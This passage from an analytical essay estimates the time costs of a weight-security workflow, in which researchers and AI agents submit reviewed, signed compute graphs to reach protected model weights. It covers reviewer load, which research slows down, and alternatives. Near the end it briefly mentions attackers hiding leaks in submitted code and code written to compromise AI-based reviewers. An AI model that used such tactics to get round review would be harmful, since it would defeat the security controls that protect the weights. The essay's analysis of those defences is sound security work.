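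The speedup also depends heavily on the size of the model and how well the code was already optimised. In PyTorch's reinforcement learning test, compiling the part that generates answers and recording its GPU work cut its time from 262 seconds to 5.4, mostly by removing Python's overhead. That model was tiny, and a large one spends more of its time on arithmetic that compilation doesn't remove. In *Trident* (2026), torch.compile ran at 0.86 to 1.03 times the speed of eager serving code that engineers had already optimised. *Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) likewise found that compilation does not speed up every graph and helps most when it avoids storing intermediate results. Researchers with direct access can compile their code too, so the speedup is a benefit of the workflow only for those who otherwise wouldn't have compiled theirs.

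Debugging on a proxy saves chip time. If a researcher debugs interactively for 100 minutes on 512 chips at $2 an hour each, the session costs about $1,700, and the chips sit idle whenever she stops to think. If she debugs on a proxy instead and makes two submissions that each occupy the chips for half an hour, they cost about $1,000 in total. If the compiling happens elsewhere and each run takes five minutes, the total is about $170.

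The workflow also makes experiments easier to repeat. The signed graph, its inputs and the compiler version record exactly what ran, whereas an interactive session may depend on a variable that someone changed earlier and forgot about. Rerunning the graph on different hardware may still give slightly different numbers.

### When the researcher is an AI agent

The model leaves out the time it takes to rewrite code so that it exports. AI agents can now do much of this rewriting. In May 2026, PyTorch released a "skill" for repairing graph breaks, a set of instructions and reference material that an agent loads when needed. With the skill, an agent passed 425 of 439 tests (96.8 percent) drawn from open-source models. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 34 percent, and it often failed because it ran out of time or chose a poor fix.

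The pass rate for export would probably be lower. One fix PyTorch recommends has Python run a print statement at the end of the compiled function, which an exported graph can't do. Frontier code may also be harder than the test cases, since PyTorch's *Dynamo*, a log of the compiler's development, describes some graph breaks as hard even for AI agents to fix.

Agents could save more time by testing code more thoroughly on the proxy. A researcher may try only three prompt lengths, while agents can try hundreds of combinations of prompt length, chip layout and extreme values overnight. If that raises the share of bugs caught on the proxy from 90 to 99 percent, it removes nine tenths of the extra time the workflow takes.

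But faster agents make the workflow slower relative to direct access. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 30 seconds instead of 5 minutes. Fixing 20 bugs then takes 10 minutes with direct access and 369 minutes with the workflow at a 90 percent catch rate, because the two submissions still take as long as before. The workflow now takes 37 times as long as direct access, up from 4.5 times. Raising the catch rate to 99 percent reduces the workflow's total to 46 minutes.

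Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, makes a similar argument about research in general. If half of the work isn't coding and nothing can replace that half, even instant coding can at most double the output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A three-hour gate would be one more step that faster coding can't shorten.

Laboratories already have reason to worry about this, because AI does much of their research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours without human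 help, up from 23 percent in March. The estimate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code that serves models. Agents may therefore be better at monitoring protected runs than at repairing the software those runs depend on.

The effect on overall progress is less certain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but The Rundown AI notes that the supply of computing power had also grown. None of these figures shows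 what share of experiments needed the protected weights.

That share matters because the draft SL5 standard would keep AI-run experiments outside the Weight Enclaves. An agent that trains a small model to test an idea doesn't have to pass the gate, however many attempts it makes. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that a protected model could send out only a high-level plan, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out. This would reduce the data leaving the enclave, but the weaker models would write the code and might make more mistakes.

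Agents that do need the protected weights could overwhelm the reviewers. If 200 researchers each have 100 agents, and each agent submits one job a day, the gate receives 20,000 jobs a day. That is ten times the earlier estimate, and reviewing them would take about 208 people instead of 21. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of this problem. Code changes per developer rose 51 percent in a year, agents accounted for over 80 percent of the growth, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed another company, where AI-written changes spent roughly a fifth longer in review than comparable human ones.

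Meta responded by letting software approve low-risk changes, which cut the median review time by 35 percent. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the usual rate, but those changes already looked safe. The incident rate also measures accidents, so it is little evidence of whether the system would catch a state-backed attacker hiding a leak. A laboratory could still start by automating approval of easy cases, such as a graph that differs from an approved one only in a layer number. For anything less routine, an AI reviewer is itself a target, and Thiergart and colleagues warn of code written to compromise AI-based review.

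### Which research would slow down most?

| Work | How often the graph changes | Likely cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Rarely, since most changes are to the prompts | Low |
| Interpretability | With most new ideas | Low for standard interventions, high for exploration |
| Fine-tuning | When the loss or update rule changes | Low with new data, moderate with a new method |
| Reinforcement learning | When the training step changes | Moderate, if tools and scoring stay outside |
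| Pretraining | Seldom during a run | Tiny in normal operation, high after a strange failure |

The workflow adds little time to evaluation because one approved graph can run thousands of different prompts. It also adds little time to most fine-tuning, if the researcher is only trying new data with an existing method.

Exploratory interpretability would slow down the most. A researcher who would normally make 20 quick checks in an afternoon, each prompted by the last, might need 20 submissions. At three hours each, the submissions would take 60 hours even if her code had no bugs.

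By contrast, the workflow usually slows pretraining very little, because start-up time hardly matters in a run of several weeks and a central team maintains the code. The exception is when a run stalls and no smaller test can show why. These stalls are expensive, so a fast emergency route would save the most money there.

### Two simpler arrangements

A laboratory could drop the graph and let researchers submit ordinary code that someone reviews and signs, as the draft standard allows. Researchers wouldn't have to rewrite anything for export, and code that runs eagerly on both sides would avoid bugs that only the compiler causes. If this cut the share of escaped bugs from 10 to 5 percent, the 20-bug experiment would take 95 minutes plus one review and run. The total would be less than the graph's 450 minutes if the review and run together took less than about six hours. A careful review might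 well take longer, and it protects the weights less than a list of allowed operations does.

The other option is a fixed menu of remote operations, such as generating text, fine-tuning on a dataset or adding a vector at a chosen layer. This is the fastest of the three options for anything on the menu, because the security team reviews each operation once and researchers can then use it repeatedly. It is also the easiest to secure, although outputs still need a limit. But an experiment that needs a new operation must wait for it to be added. If that takes two working weeks, or 4,800 minutes, the menu takes less time on average than the graph's 350 extra minutes only if it covers at least about 93 percent of experiments. That seems achievable for evaluation and ordinary fine-tuning, but very unlikely for interpretability.

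It is probably best to combine the approaches, using a menu for routine work and graphs for new ideas. When several researchers submit much the same graph, the security team can add it to the menu. Only the few experiments that need Python running alongside the weights would then use reviewed ordinary code, and a day's wait for careful review is easier to justify for those.
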